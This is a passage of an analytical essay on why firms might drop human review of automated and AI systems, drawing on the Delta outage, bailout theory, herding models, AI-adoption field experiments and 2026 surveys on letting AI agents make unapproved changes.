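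It was less clear whether Delta's managers were to blame for the slow recovery. Delta said that 60 per cent of its most important applications ran on Windows and that staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. It also lost track of its crews when a tracking tool failed. A lawyer for Microsoft accused Delta of failing to modernise its technology. But Fortune (2024) reported that analysts at Bernstein did not blame a lack of investment, since Delta had spent about 2.25 per cent of its 2023 revenue on assets other than aircraft, against an industry average of 2 per cent. An airline software executive told Travel Weekly that luck, such as who was on shift that night, might also have played a part.

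The leaders of Delta Air Lines faced mild consequences. The company's 2025 proxy statement reported that executives' annual bonuses for 2024 paid out at about 131 per cent of target. The half that depended on operations paid nearly twice its target, partly because it measured goals monthly, so a disastrous week in July could cause only a few to be missed. A bonus designed this way gives executives little reason to spend money on preventing a rare disaster.

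Delta's chief operating officer, Mike Spanos, left at the end of August and received $2.68 million under the airline's severance plan. FlightGlobal's *Delta operations chief Spanos to depart for new job* reported that Delta would not say whether he had resigned or been fired. Severance often accompanies a forced departure, but according to Quartz, Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, told staff that Spanos had mentioned other job opportunities before the outage. Bastian had also said that Spanos, who was new to aviation, did not lead the response.

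The government later closed its investigation of Delta without a penalty, finding that the airline had properly refunded and helped its passengers. Delta thanked it for recognising "the catastrophic circumstances we faced as an industry". Southwest was not part of an industry-wide failure when it cancelled almost 17,000 flights in December 2022, after a storm that its outdated software could not cope with. It agreed to a civil penalty of $140 million, which Fortune (2025) described as the largest the government had imposed on an airline for consumer protection violations.

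The government seems to have forgiven Delta because its failure was shared, but the administration had also changed. The Biden administration penalised Southwest and opened the investigation of Delta, which the Trump administration closed. In December 2025 the Trump administration also waived the last $11 million that Southwest owed, even though Southwest had failed alone. Delta may still face consequences from the outage. In June 2026, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026), passengers were still suing Delta, and Delta and CrowdStrike were suing each other.

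If every firm is equally likely to be singled out, that risk hardly changes the model's tipping point. Suppose that when ten firms fail together, the slowest to recover faces the full penalty of 100 and the other nine face 20. The average penalty is 28, which raises the tipping point only from 0.58 to 0.61. But an executive who knows that their own firm would be slowest should expect a penalty close to 100, so failing alongside other firms would give them little protection.

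### Why governments rescue many firms but not one

Governments can also forgive shared failure, perhaps on a larger scale than boards do. *Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) explains why a regulator might let one bank fail but rescue several. When one bank fails, a healthy competitor that knows how to run it can buy it. When many fail, too few healthy banks are left to buy them, and selling to outsiders who would run them badly wastes much of their value. The regulator may then find a rescue cheaper, even after promising never to attempt one.

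Banks can foresee this. Suppose each of two banks fails with probability $p$. A rescue is worth $b$ to a bank's owners, and buying a failed rival cheaply is worth $s$. If the banks lend to different industries and their failures are independent, each can expect $p(1-p)s$ from buying the other and $p^2b$ from a rescue when both fail. If they lend to the same industry and always fail together, each can expect $pb$. They prefer to fail together when

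$$p\,b > p(1-p)\,s + p^2 b,$$

which simplifies to $b > s$. However likely failure is, the banks copy each other whenever a rescue is worth more than the chance to buy a rival.

The regulator could make $b$ small by taking most of the owners' shares in return for a rescue. Acharya and Yorulmazer point out that owners left with only a small stake may run the bank badly. The regulator could also promise never to rescue a bank, but the banks would have no reason to believe it.

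Small banks have more reason to copy large ones than the reverse, because a small bank usually can't afford to buy a large one that fails. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite a study by Jain and Gupta in which regional American banks followed 24 large banks into lending to developing countries before the debt crisis of 1982. Reputational herding could also explain this pattern, and Acharya and Yorulmazer don't settle which motive matters more.

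Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. In a crisis, a central bank relies on tools that affect the whole economy, such as lower interest rates, so part of the cost is the same however many banks are in trouble. Suppose a rescue costs the public $10 billion and each bank failure would cost it $3 billion. The government would let three banks fail, at a cost of $9 billion, but it would rescue four, because their failures would cost $12 billion.

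A cautious bank gives up profits in good years and gains little from its caution in a crisis, when the government supports everyone. Farhi and Tirole conclude that "it is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles", and illustrate this with Charles Prince's remark about dancing while the music plays. Each bank's gamble makes the others more likely to gamble, as in the tipping model, but here the government's response is what makes gambling safer. They also argue that splitting up banks would not help, because the problem is the risk banks take together. If supervision is expensive, they would concentrate it on the institutions a government would be most tempted to rescue.

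Acharya and Yorulmazer call their explanation more specific to banking than explanations based on reputation, but parts of it apply elsewhere. In *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation*, Chari and Kehoe (2013) derive a similar temptation to intervene from costly bankruptcies that give managers an incentive to perform. Firms outside banking can go bankrupt too, and the United States rescued General Motors and Chrysler in 2008 and 2009, partly to protect jobs and suppliers. During the CrowdStrike outage, airlines that had escaped the fault could take some of the stranded passengers, much as a healthy bank takes over a failed one, but this would have been impossible if every airline had stopped. An analyst quoted in Fortune said JetBlue had picked up some of the passengers.

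A firm that has dropped review could benefit similarly if the public can't easily do without what it provides. California could suspend Cruise's driverless cars in 2023 because few people depended on them. If most of a city's taxis were driverless and shared a fault, a regulator might let them keep running at lower speeds rather than leave people stranded. A chain of shoe shops whose refund systems had all failed would get no such help, because customers could shop elsewhere.

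Even a generous rescue may do nothing for the executive who made the decision. The government saved General Motors but asked its chief executive, Rick Wagoner, to resign, and he did. Rescues mainly protect owners, creditors and customers. They give a board a reason to tolerate shared risks, but an executive has the same reason only if he or she owns many shares or expects to keep the job.

### Copying what is common and copying what succeeds

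All these arguments depend on executives counting how many peers have removed review, but executives might instead look at which peers are doing best. Organisational researchers distinguish firms that copy common practices, because these seem legitimate and safe, from firms that copy visibly successful peers, because they think the practice caused the success. An executive who wants protection from blame needs the practice to be common, since pointing to one successful competitor is a weak defence after a disaster, while an executive trying to learn what works may follow a single successful firm.

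Almirall and colleagues compared the two rules in a simulation of 1,000 firms. Each firm could see about four others on average, and adopted a digital technology once enough of them had it. A firm counted all the firms it could see under one rule, and only those outperforming it under the other. At the start, 1 per cent of firms used the technology. Almirall and colleagues defined a cascade as a rapid takeoff in which at least half of firms adopted it.

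| | Firms copied what was common | Firms copied those doing better |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a cascade | 0% | 99% |
| Typical share of firms using the technology at the end | 1.2% | 90% |

If an executive can see four firms and one has adopted the technology, the adoption rate is 25 per cent. But if that firm is also the only one doing better than the executive's own, the rate among more successful firms is 100 per cent. Copying what is common can keep a practice in place, but it can't easily start one. This fits the difficulty of using shared blame to explain why the first firms remove review.

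The cascades in the simulation depend heavily on how profitable the technology is. Digital firms grew by 150 per cent a period on average, compared with 15 per cent for the others. When Almirall and colleagues reduced this tenfold advantage to twofold or less, the cascades disappeared. Few firms could expect gains on that scale from dismissing reviewers. The cascades also disappeared when each firm could see 100 or more others. Almirall and colleagues present the simulation to explain a mechanism and did not fit it to any real industry.

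Within those limits, the outcome depends heavily on which firms move early. When Almirall and colleagues made all firms equally receptive, 20 per cent of runs produced a cascade. When they made 5 per cent of firms unusually receptive and the rest slightly more cautious, 86 per cent did. Cascades were also far more common when many other firms could see the earliest adopters than when the earliest adopters all belonged to one close group.

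Copying winners can mislead executives when failures are rare, even if it sounds more sensible than copying the crowd. Suppose 50 of 100 similar firms remove human review. Each saves $1 million a year but takes on a 2 per cent yearly chance of losing $100 million. After five years, about 45 of them are $5 million ahead of the firms that kept their reviewers, and about five have suffered the $100 million loss. On average, removing review has cost the 50 firms $5 million each. Yet the 45 best performers have all removed it, so an executive who studies only those firms will find no reason to keep reviewers.

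Executives who copy the crowd also respond differently to a disaster than those who copy winners. If a firm fails but still has no reviewers, working without them is as common as before, so executives who copy the crowd have no reason to change course. Executives who copy winners stop following that firm's example. If several well-known firms fail in the same year, those executives may bring their reviewers back long before most of their peers do.

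## Whether firms copy their rivals' investment in AI

Firms can adopt a technology at about the same time without copying one another, so economists have recently used experiments to test for copying. They ask managers how many of their competitors use AI, give the true figure to a randomly chosen group of the managers, and then compare that group's plans with the others'. Because the group is chosen at random, a difference in plans too large to be due to chance must come from learning the figure.

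### Italian firms and robots

In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) included such an experiment in the Bank of Italy's 2025 survey of firms with at least 20 employees. About 3,080 firms answered the relevant questions. Each first guessed what share of firms of its size and sector already used AI or robots. Most guessed far too low, and the average guess was 24.6 percentage points below the true figure, which came from the previous year's survey.

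Half the firms then saw the true figure. They moved their estimates only about a quarter of the way towards it, but this was enough to raise their forecasts. They expected 27.4 per cent of their competitors to use these technologies by 2027, while the other firms expected 19.3 per cent. The table shows the firms' own plans for predictive AI, which makes forecasts such as credit scores, and generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

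| Firms planning to use by 2027 | Without the figure | With the figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 37.6% | 44.3% | +6.7 points |
| Predictive AI | 48.1% | 50.2% | +2.1 points |
| Generative AI | 52.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

Only the difference for robots is statistically significant.

Cullen and colleagues also estimated how strongly firms respond to one another. For every 10 points by which a firm had underestimated its competitors, the true figure raised its forecast of their future use by about 3.4 points, and its own chance of planning to use robots by about 2.4 points. The strength of the response is the ratio of the two:

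$$\frac{\text{change in own plans}}{\text{change in expected use by competitors}} \approx \frac{2.4}{3.4} \approx 0.7.$$

Their own estimate is 0.704, so a firm that expects another 10 per cent of its competitors to adopt becomes about 7 points more likely to plan for robots itself. This is strategic complementarity, and its size affects whether copying can carry a whole industry to an extreme. Suppose 1 per cent of firms install robots for reasons of their own and everybody notices. Another 0.704 per cent follow, then 0.704² per cent follow those, and the total comes to

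$$1 + 0.704 + 0.704^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.704} \approx 3.4 \text{ per cent}.$$

Copying more than triples the original change and then dies out. An industry can tip only if the ratio exceeds 1 over some range, so that each wave of imitators is larger than the last. The Italian estimate doesn't rule this out, because its margin of error runs from about 0.3 to 1.1, and the ratio could exceed 1 over some range even if its average is below 1.

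For AI the estimated ratios were close to zero, at 0.02 and 0.07, but values up to about 0.5 would also fit the data. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Italian firms ignore their competitors' use of AI. Cullen and colleagues suggest that more firms already planned to use AI, which left less room for an increase, and that firms may be warier of following competitors who are still experimenting. The result may also reflect the figure firms were given, which combined AI with robots. A manufacturer told that half its competitors used one or the other could reasonably have thought of robots.

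Some managers may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, but they would then probably have exaggerated their plans for AI as well. A harder problem was that most firms could correct their first guess after seeing the true figure, and some evidently did. To calculate the ratios, Cullen and colleagues replaced the guesses with estimates based on similar firms that never saw the figure. The 6.7-point difference doesn't depend on these estimates.

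### AI investment in twelve countries

Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders*, asked about AI alone and found a clear effect. Their experiment was part of a European Central Bank survey and covered 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries. Interviewers asked a senior executive at each firm, mostly by telephone, to estimate what share of similar firms had invested in AI by June 2025, both in the firm's own country and in Germany, France and Italy. On average, the executives guessed 14 percentage points too low for domestic firms and 7 points too low for foreign ones.

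Half the executives then heard both true figures. They planned to put 10.13 per cent of their firm's investment over the next year into AI, compared with 8.33 per cent among those who heard nothing. The information therefore raised AI's planned share of investment by about a fifth.

Baumann and colleagues could separate the influence of domestic and foreign firms because executives misjudged the two groups by different amounts. An executive who was right about foreign firms but guessed far too low for domestic ones learned mainly about domestic firms. When executives expected one more percentage point of domestic peers to invest in AI, they raised AI's share of their own investment by 0.57 points. The estimate for foreign peers was −0.22, which could easily be due to chance.

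The Italian ratio of 0.704 concerns whether a firm plans to use robots at all, while the EU ratio of 0.57 concerns how much of its investment goes to AI, so the calculation that gave 3.4 can't be repeated here. The EU effect is large in proportional terms. Executives without the information expected about 24 per cent of domestic peers to invest. If that expectation rose by a tenth, to about 26 per cent, planned spending on AI would rise by about 16 per cent.

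Most of these firms were going to spend something on AI anyway, and the experiment found no clear effect on whether a firm would invest at all. It also provided little evidence about the 30 per cent of firms that weren't using AI, because the figure for domestic peers hardly changed what those firms expected. The evidence is therefore mainly about firms that already use AI and are deciding how much further to go, which includes any firm thinking of dropping human review.

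### From plans to adoption

Telling an interviewer about a plan does not commit a firm to carrying it out. The registration of the Italian experiment, *An Experiment on AI Adoption*, includes a plan to ask some of the firms a year later what they had actually done.

A German experiment followed firms for a year. According to its registration, *Firms' AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2024), it was to divide about 6,000 firms into three groups in June 2024. One group would receive no information, another would read about studies in which generative AI had raised productivity, and the third would learn how many firms in its industry used AI. *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2025) reports that the information made firms more optimistic about how much AI could raise productivity. A year later, firms were more likely to have adopted AI if the person who answered the survey had a lot of authority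 over decisions.

This is the best evidence that such information changes what firms do as well as what they say. But Menkhoff traces the adoption to new beliefs about productivity, which makes it a case of learning. Separately, news about competitors led firms that already used AI to cut their prices, as one might expect when a firm learns that its advantage is less unusual than it thought. The same news made firms that had not yet adopted AI more optimistic about their own business. If they had mainly feared being left behind, it should presumably have made them more pessimistic.

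### Competition, learning or reputation

Managers may copy rivals for several reasons. Cullen et al. and Baumann et al. focus on learning and competition for customers, and neither study isolates the role of the manager's reputation.

To separate the effect of competition from that of learning, both teams compared markets with many rivals to markets that a few firms dominate. A firm with no competitors could still learn from similar firms elsewhere, but it would have no customers to lose to them. So if competition matters most, firms should respond more strongly in markets with many rivals.

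| Estimated response to peers | Less concentrated markets | More concentrated markets |
|---|---|---|
| Italian firms, robots | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| EU firms, AI | 0.80 | 0.42 |

The two studies find opposite patterns, and neither estimates the difference precisely. Cullen and colleagues conclude that learning must play some part because firms in concentrated markets also responded. Baumann and colleagues interpret their pattern as a sign of competition but warn that the estimate for less concentrated markets is unreliable.

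Even a precise result would not rule out reputation as an explanation. Jayaraman and colleagues found that boards excuse more of a shared loss when a firm has many similar peers, so an executive who wants to avoid blame should also copy more in a crowded market. The difference between domestic and foreign peers is just as ambiguous. A Portuguese firm may compete mainly with other Portuguese firms and learn most from them, but its board probably also compares its chief executive with theirs.

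Ownership is a better clue to why these firms copy their rivals. In the EU sample, about 80 per cent belonged to a family, a group of entrepreneurs or a single person, and fewer than 2 per cent had public shareholders. More than half had fewer than 15 employees. People who own and run a firm have no board to impress, and few of them are looking for another job. Some of the executives who answered were surely hired managers, but the managers with most to fear from a board work at large listed companies, which hardly appear in the sample. Competition and learning are therefore more likely than career concerns to explain most of the copying.

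Investing in AI is also very different from removing oversight. When Baumann and colleagues asked why firms used AI, 28 per cent chose improving their core processes and only 12 per cent chose reducing personnel costs. A lender could spend its whole AI budget on software that helps its loan reviewers find mistakes. If an AI project disappoints, the firm usually loses what it spent, whereas a lender that drops its reviewers may risk the entire business. A manager might readily copy competitors when the possible loss is a small part of the budget but refuse when the possible loss is larger.

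Executives may also copy AI investment that their rivals have exaggerated. *Caught up in the AI rat race* compares how much listed American firms said about their AI investment with how much they invested, ranking each firm against its peers on both. Firms under more pressure from their competitors' technology tended to overstate their investment, except where they had valuable secrets to protect. Those that overstated it because of this pressure attracted more capital but ran less efficiently than firms that reported accurately. If firms exaggerate automation in the same way, an executive who believes their announcements could dismiss reviewers to match competitors that have kept theirs.

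### What managers gain from following a fashion

Investors' willingness to reward talk about AI suggests that managers may benefit personally from adopting what is popular. Staw and Epstein (2000) studied this possibility in *What Bandwagons Bring*, using management techniques of the 1990s such as employee empowerment, teamwork and total quality management, which asks everyone in a firm to help prevent defects. They measured how often published reports linked large American companies with these techniques, and how far the companies had put total quality management into practice.

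Companies associated with the techniques did not perform better financially, but people admired them more, thought them more innovative and rated their management more highly. The companies also paid their chief executives more.

Ping Wang found something similar for information technology in *Chasing the Hottest IT* (2010), which followed 109 large companies for a decade. The fashions included e-commerce, data warehouses and customer relationship management software. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology*, Wang counted articles that mentioned both a company and a technology that was gaining popularity. Companies with more of these articles scored higher in the next list of America's Most Admired Companies. Wang separately examined companies that had invested in the fashionable technologies.

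| | Company performance | Reputation | Executive pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies linked with popular management techniques (Staw and Epstein) | No better | Higher | Higher |
| Companies the press linked with fashionable technology (Wang) | No better | Higher | Higher |
| Companies that invested in fashionable technology (Wang) | Worse at first, better later | Higher | Higher |

The bottom row shows that companies that bought the fashionable technology eventually did better, so some of their executives may have been paid for good judgement rather than enriching themselves at the company's expense. But companies that the press merely associated with a technology also gained in reputation and paid their executives more, without performing better. An executive who cares about pay therefore has a reason to be seen adopting AI, whether or not it helps the company.

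These are correlations, and a celebrated chief executive might attract both press coverage and high pay whatever techniques the company used. Abrahamson (1996) argues that managers follow fashions partly to learn about techniques that could help when technical or economic change has left their organisation performing worse than it needs to. Learning is therefore as hard to rule out as a motive here as in the experiments.

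The fashion studies support the oversight claim's premise that managers gain when others think well of them. They measure rewards for joining a trend, not penalties after it goes wrong, so they don't test whether boards forgive a failure that peers share. The rewards could, however, help explain why the first few firms move, which shared blame can't. Wang measured coverage of technologies that were still becoming more popular. An executive could earn that kind of credit before a practice was common enough to protect them from blame.

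*Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion* argues that firms tend to follow one another when the gains from an innovation are hard to measure, and gives downsizing as an example. The gains from dismissing reviewers are also hard to measure, because severe failures are rare, and this makes a fashion for removing review more likely. Fashion could also work in the opposite direction. If the business press admired companies for careful human oversight, an executive could gain by hiring reviewers, or by announcing an oversight programme and giving the reviewers no time to do the work.

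### An experiment that would isolate reputation

To find out whether executives copy their peers to protect their careers, researchers would have to change what an executive's board knows about those peers while leaving everything else the same. This would separate reputation from learning and competition, because all three depend on what the executive knows about the peers, but only reputation also depends on whether the people who judge the executive know it.

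Suppose researchers recruit executives who are each deciding whether to keep human review of an automated process. Every executive receives the same evidence about how often the system fails. The researchers then vary two things at random. Some executives learn that few of their peers have removed review, and others that most have. Separately, half the executives learn that their board will see the same figure at their next appraisal, and half that it won't. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

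| Executives who remove review | Few peers have removed it | Most peers have removed it | Effect of peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board won't see the figure | 30% | 42% | 12 points |
| Board will see the figure | 28% | 52% | 24 points |

Executives in the top row can still learn from their peers and worry about losing customers to them, so the 12 points measure mainly those motives. The same motives are at work in the bottom row, together with the knowledge that the board can compare the executive with others. The difference between the rows is therefore the part due to reputation:

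$$(52-28) - (42-30) = 12 \text{ points}.$$

If the effect were the same in all the rows, executives would be copying for reasons other than shared blame, and the theory would have failed a direct test.

The researchers can give different executives different figures about their peers without lying, because the share of firms without reviewers will differ between, say, firms of the same size and firms in the same region. An executive may trust one comparison more, but this affects both rows equally, so the subtraction removes it. It is more important that the board see the figure only after the executive's decision is final. A board that saw it earlier might order the executive to remove review, and the experiment would then measure the board's opinion instead of the executive's caution.

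A further variation could test whether executives expect to be forgiven for a failure because their peers also removed reviewers, or because their peers' systems failed at the same time. Researchers could tell some executives that the peers without reviewers use the same supplier's system as they do, and others that those peers use different systems with the same failure rate. The supplier should make little difference if executives are relying on having followed common practice, but if they are relying on failing together, they should be much more willing to remove review when they share a supplier, because a single fault would then affect them all.

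Researchers should use the firm's actions as the outcome, since plans and announcements are unreliable. Six months later, they could count the people with authority to stop an automated decision and the minutes those people have for each case. Otherwise, a firm whose reviewers had no time to judge cases would count as having kept its oversight.

Such an experiment would measure the difference between two differences, so it would need about four times as many firms as a simple comparison to detect an effect of the same size. The Italian experiment needed about 3,000 firms to narrowly detect a difference of 6.7 points, which implies about 12,000 firms here. Also, few boards would agree to take part.

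A smaller version could ask a few hundred executives to each decide several hypothetical cases. Almog's experiment with freelancers shows that the central idea can work, because changing only what an evaluator would see changed how the freelancers used AI. Hypothetical decisions don't put the executives' careers at risk, so to give them a stake, the researchers could have experienced company directors assess their choices and pay a bonus to the executives the directors would hire.

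They could also include owners who run their own firms, whom no board can dismiss. If these owners copied their peers as much as hired executives with watchful boards did, career concerns would probably add little to the copying.

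## Whether firms are removing human review, and whether careers depend on it

By late 2026 many large companies let AI systems do some work without a person's approval, but most still had people approve changes to important systems. This evidence comes mainly from surveys, usually by companies that sell AI products or advice about AI.

### What AI may do without approval

*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For each of five kinds of AI, including chatbots and predictive models, between 54 and 59 per cent said their team's systems could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes with no human approval. Pogorelec names no sponsor but quotes the chief executive of Avanade, a consultancy that helps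 companies adopt AI.

A survey by Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, seems to contradict this. According to *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026), 63 per cent of the 1,100 respondents rarely or never let AI agents complete tasks without human intervention, and 60 per cent said their organisations block agents from making unapproved system changes. Stack Overflow sells access to programmers' answers, which are worth more if firms distrust what AI produces by itself.

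Both results can be true of the same firm. A bank may let a chatbot answer questions about opening hours unaided, yet require an engineer's approval before an agent changes the payment system. A system that acts "without routine review" may also have someone monitoring it who can step in. The surveys also reached different people, since Vanson Bourne asked decision-makers what they believed their teams were doing, while many of Stack Overflow's respondents do the work themselves.

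Firms may also want more automation than they are ready to allow. *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations* (Kobie, 2026) reports on a survey published by Riverbed, which sells network-monitoring software. In the survey, 90 per cent of IT managers and technology leaders wanted agents to power autonomous IT operations within two years, but 77 per cent said their organisation did not want AI to make operational decisions without human approval. People with technical skills were the most pessimistic.

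Some large firms have publicly described how they divide work between AI agents and people. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) reports that agents at Duke Energy coordinate simulations for planning the electricity grid, but engineers check the results and decide what to do. At DBS Bank, 70 to 80 specialised agents may work in sequence on a credit memo, and people are still responsible for the final analysis. Lorica warns that most such accounts come from suppliers or the companies themselves.

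Even where a person must approve AI output, approval may be a formality. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 45 per cent of respondents believed their people used AI output without checking whether it was accurate or suitable. Respondents wanted approval to be quicker and stricter. Eighty-seven per cent said AI projects needed faster authorisation to stay competitive, and 91 per cent of that group said their organisation needed to improve how it approves and monitors AI.

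### A sudden fall in August

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that firms became much more cautious between July and August, based on a monthly survey about AI agents by the technology news site VentureBeat. One question was about whether firms let agents change production systems, the ones their customers and staff use, based on automated tests alone. Among firms that use agents, the share already allowing this for some changes, or building towards it within a year, fell from 75 to 56 per cent. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 per cent.

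The August figure of 56 per cent includes the 24 per cent of firms that were still working towards allowing unreviewed changes. The other 32 per cent already allowed them, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes.

| | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations surveyed | 157 | 108 | 140 |
| Allowed unreviewed changes or were building towards it | Two-thirds | 75% | 56% |
| Had an agent or AI feature that passed tests and then failed customers | 50% | 49% | 61% |

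The June results come from VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), and the July sample size comes from the consultancy Renascence. The August failure figure covers only organisations that test their AI before release, so part of the increase may come from the narrower group.

The July and August respondents were different people, all of them VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. For random samples of these sizes, the margin of error on the 19-point fall would be about 12 points either way, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But volunteers may differ from month to month, and the margin of error does not account for that.

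VentureBeat checked one such difference. People with the final say over AI purchases made up 53 per cent of respondents in August, compared with 44 per cent in July. In July, 88 per cent of these buyers worked at firms that allowed unreviewed changes or were building towards them. For the July total to be 75 per cent, the share among everyone else must have been about 65 per cent. If July had had August's mix of respondents, the total would have been

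$$0.53 \times 88 + 0.47 \times 65 \approx 77 \text{ per cent}.$$

The larger number of buyers should therefore have raised the August figure by about two points, but the figure fell. Among buyers alone, it fell from 88 to 61 per cent.

July may have been the unusual month. It had the smallest sample, and according to VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, the share of firms that fully trusted automated tests nearly tripled between June and July, although agents that had passed the tests were failing customers as often as before. If the June figure covers only firms that use agents, as the other figures do, the fall from June to August is about 11 points, which could be due to chance. If it covers every firm surveyed, the comparable August figure is 47 per cent and the fall is about 20 points, which is too large to be due to chance.

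Firms also kept buying automated tests while they became less willing to rely on them alone. The share of respondents using OpenAI's own testing tools rose from 31 to 59 per cent in a month. A jump that large itself suggests that the August respondents may have been a different sort of firm.

### From two-thirds to 22 per cent and back

A survey by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG seems to show an even faster change. According to *Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice* (Blake, 2026), KPMG found in October that the share of technology companies barring autonomous decisions in some high-risk uses had risen from 22 to 67 per cent in a single quarter. Over the same period, the share using AI agents reached 100 per cent.

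KPMG's earlier results make this look more like a return to normal. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Technology Q1 2026* (2026) put the share at about two-thirds in the first quarter (64 or 69 per cent; the layout is ambiguous). Across all industries it was 43 per cent, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Technology companies would therefore have had to drop most of their prohibitions in the spring and restore them by the autumn.

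Chance can't explain swings of this size. KPMG's *Q2 2026 AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Technology* (2026) covered 100 senior leaders at American technology companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. If the third-quarter survey was similar, chance would account for a change of about 12 points, not 45. It is more likely that KPMG changed the question, the list of answers or the people it asked than that the companies changed their policies twice.

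KPMG's survey answers have moved together like this before. In KPMG (2025), the share of companies that required human oversight because they weren't comfortable with autonomous agents rose from 45 to 61 per cent in one quarter. The share taking a looser approach, in which a person validates outputs but does not oversee each action, also rose, from 25 to 42 per cent. So did the share that wanted agents from trusted suppliers, from 55 to 74 per cent. A real move towards stricter oversight should have made the looser approach less popular. Respondents seem instead to have selected more options overall.

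KPMG sells advice on governing AI, so it benefits when firms rush to adopt stricter controls. That may help explain why the rise from 22 to 67 per cent became news when the earlier fall did not, though it is no reason to think KPMG invented the figures.

### What could make many firms cautious at once

If the August fall in VentureBeat's survey was real, managers might have been copying one another, but several other causes could produce the same pattern.

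In July, VentureBeat found that firms whose agents had failed customers were more likely than other firms to be moving to cut human review. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a firm's own failures made it cautious. According to Renascence, 85 per cent of the firms with such failures were moving to cut review, which implies a share of roughly 65 per cent among the others. The firms with failures trusted automated tests less, yet they were quicker to give agents more freedom.

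The heaviest users of agents have the most opportunities to fail and also the most to save by dropping human review. That may be the whole explanation. Managers may also have been unwilling to change course, as in Prendergast and Stole's model. A firm's own failures don't readily explain why the whole group became more cautious a month later. Widely reported failures at other firms might explain it, but VentureBeat did not ask about them.

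Regulation doesn't fit the timing well as an explanation. The European Union had postponed its oversight rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, and those rules don't cover most software changes anyway. Regulation should also have affected lenders and hospitals more than shops, but VentureBeat published no comparison by industry to check this against.

Firms may also be keeping human review because of cost rather than fear. Technology Magazine's *While AI Scales, Capabilities Are Tested* (2026) reports that in KPMG's global survey for the second quarter, nearly half of business leaders said they had already scaled back AI agents because the costs outweighed the benefits. A firm that uses fewer agents has less reason to build a system that lets them work without review.

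Firms may also have heard the same advice. Consultancies and research firms speak to thousands of executives each quarter, and their warnings can lead many of them to change plans at once, even if none looks at a competitor. Not all of the advice in 2026 favoured caution. In its third-quarter report, Gartner (2026), which sells research and advice to executives, added two AI risks to its top five emerging risks for business: miscalculating an AI strategy and losing ground to competitors that use AI.

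VentureBeat may have influenced its respondents. On 23 July it published the June results, including the finding that half of firms had released an agent that passed their tests and then failed a customer. Some readers who answered in August had probably seen that finding. They could have become more cautious because they learned something about automated tests, or because they noticed that other firms were reconsidering.

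Plumb rules out an essay calling for slower AI development as a cause of the fall since July, because Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published it in September and VentureBeat had finished its survey in August. The figures also make chance and the larger number of buyers unlikely explanations, but they can't separate the remaining causes. To detect herding, researchers would have to survey the same firms more than once, ask what they believed their competitors were doing, and check whether those beliefs changed before the firms' own plans did. The field experiments on AI investment measured such beliefs but did not cover human review.

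### Whether executives feel exposed

Executives seem to connect AI with their own careers. *AI-driven job insecurity hits the C-suite amid scaling concerns* (Tilo, 2026) reports a poll by the consultancy ADAPTOVATE of 300 top executives at large firms in the United States and Canada. In the poll, 83 per cent said that their ability to extend AI from trials to the whole firm already shapes their performance evaluation and job security. Fewer, 61 per cent, worried that failing to embed AI within two years could be fatal to the business.

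ADAPTOVATE concluded that executives are more nervous for themselves than for their firms, but the two statements differ greatly in strength. An executive can agree that AI affects their evaluation without being afraid, since the evaluation may go well, but few people would call a risk "fatal" lightly. Comparing the two fears would require asking executives how likely they thought they were to lose their jobs and how likely their firms were to fail. ADAPTOVATE also sells help with the kind of organisational change that executives say they are struggling with.

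A less prominent result of the poll is more relevant to oversight. When asked why promising AI trials were not spreading, 82 per cent of the executives blamed internal gatekeepers, who include the people who control how models are overseen. If an executive is evaluated on spreading AI, and the need for a risk officer's approval delays it, the executive has a personal reason to weaken the risk officer's role. This reason does not depend on what competitors have done or on hoping to be forgiven after a failure.

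Other polls suggest similar pressure. A 2025 Harris Poll for Dataiku, which sells software for building AI systems, found that 74 per cent of chief executives thought they could lose their job within two years if AI did not bring measurable gains. *Most CEOs fear underinvesting in AI* (Dunham, 2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of 2,500 chief executives in 23 countries feared their businesses were investing too little in AI. Cisco, which ran that survey, sells the network equipment that much of this investment would buy.

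| Sponsor | What executives said | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPTOVATE | 83% said scaling AI shapes their evaluation and job security | Help with organisational change |
| Dataiku | 74% thought they could lose their job if AI brought no measurable gains | AI software |
| Cisco | Nearly two-thirds feared their business was underinvesting in AI | Network equipment |

All three sponsors benefit if executives believe they are moving too slowly. The Cisco result is also the weakest evidence about careers, because a chief executive may simply fear losing customers.

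Even taken at face value, these polls measure only the penalty for doing too little, which pushes executives towards removing review. None of the three covered how a board would treat an executive whose system caused a disaster, or whether it would matter that competitors ran the same system. The polls therefore support the premise that executives care about their reputations, but not that shared failure is forgiven. They also count somewhat against the rival view, at least for top executives, since a manager who fears being too slow is unlikely to be too cautious.

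Dunham's article suggests that investors may be applying this pressure. Anna Tavis, a professor of human resources at New York University, told Dunham that layoffs signal to the stock market that a company is becoming efficient, when often the opposite is happening. If investors see layoffs this way, Brandenburger and Polak's model predicts that some executives will dismiss reviewers the firm needs.

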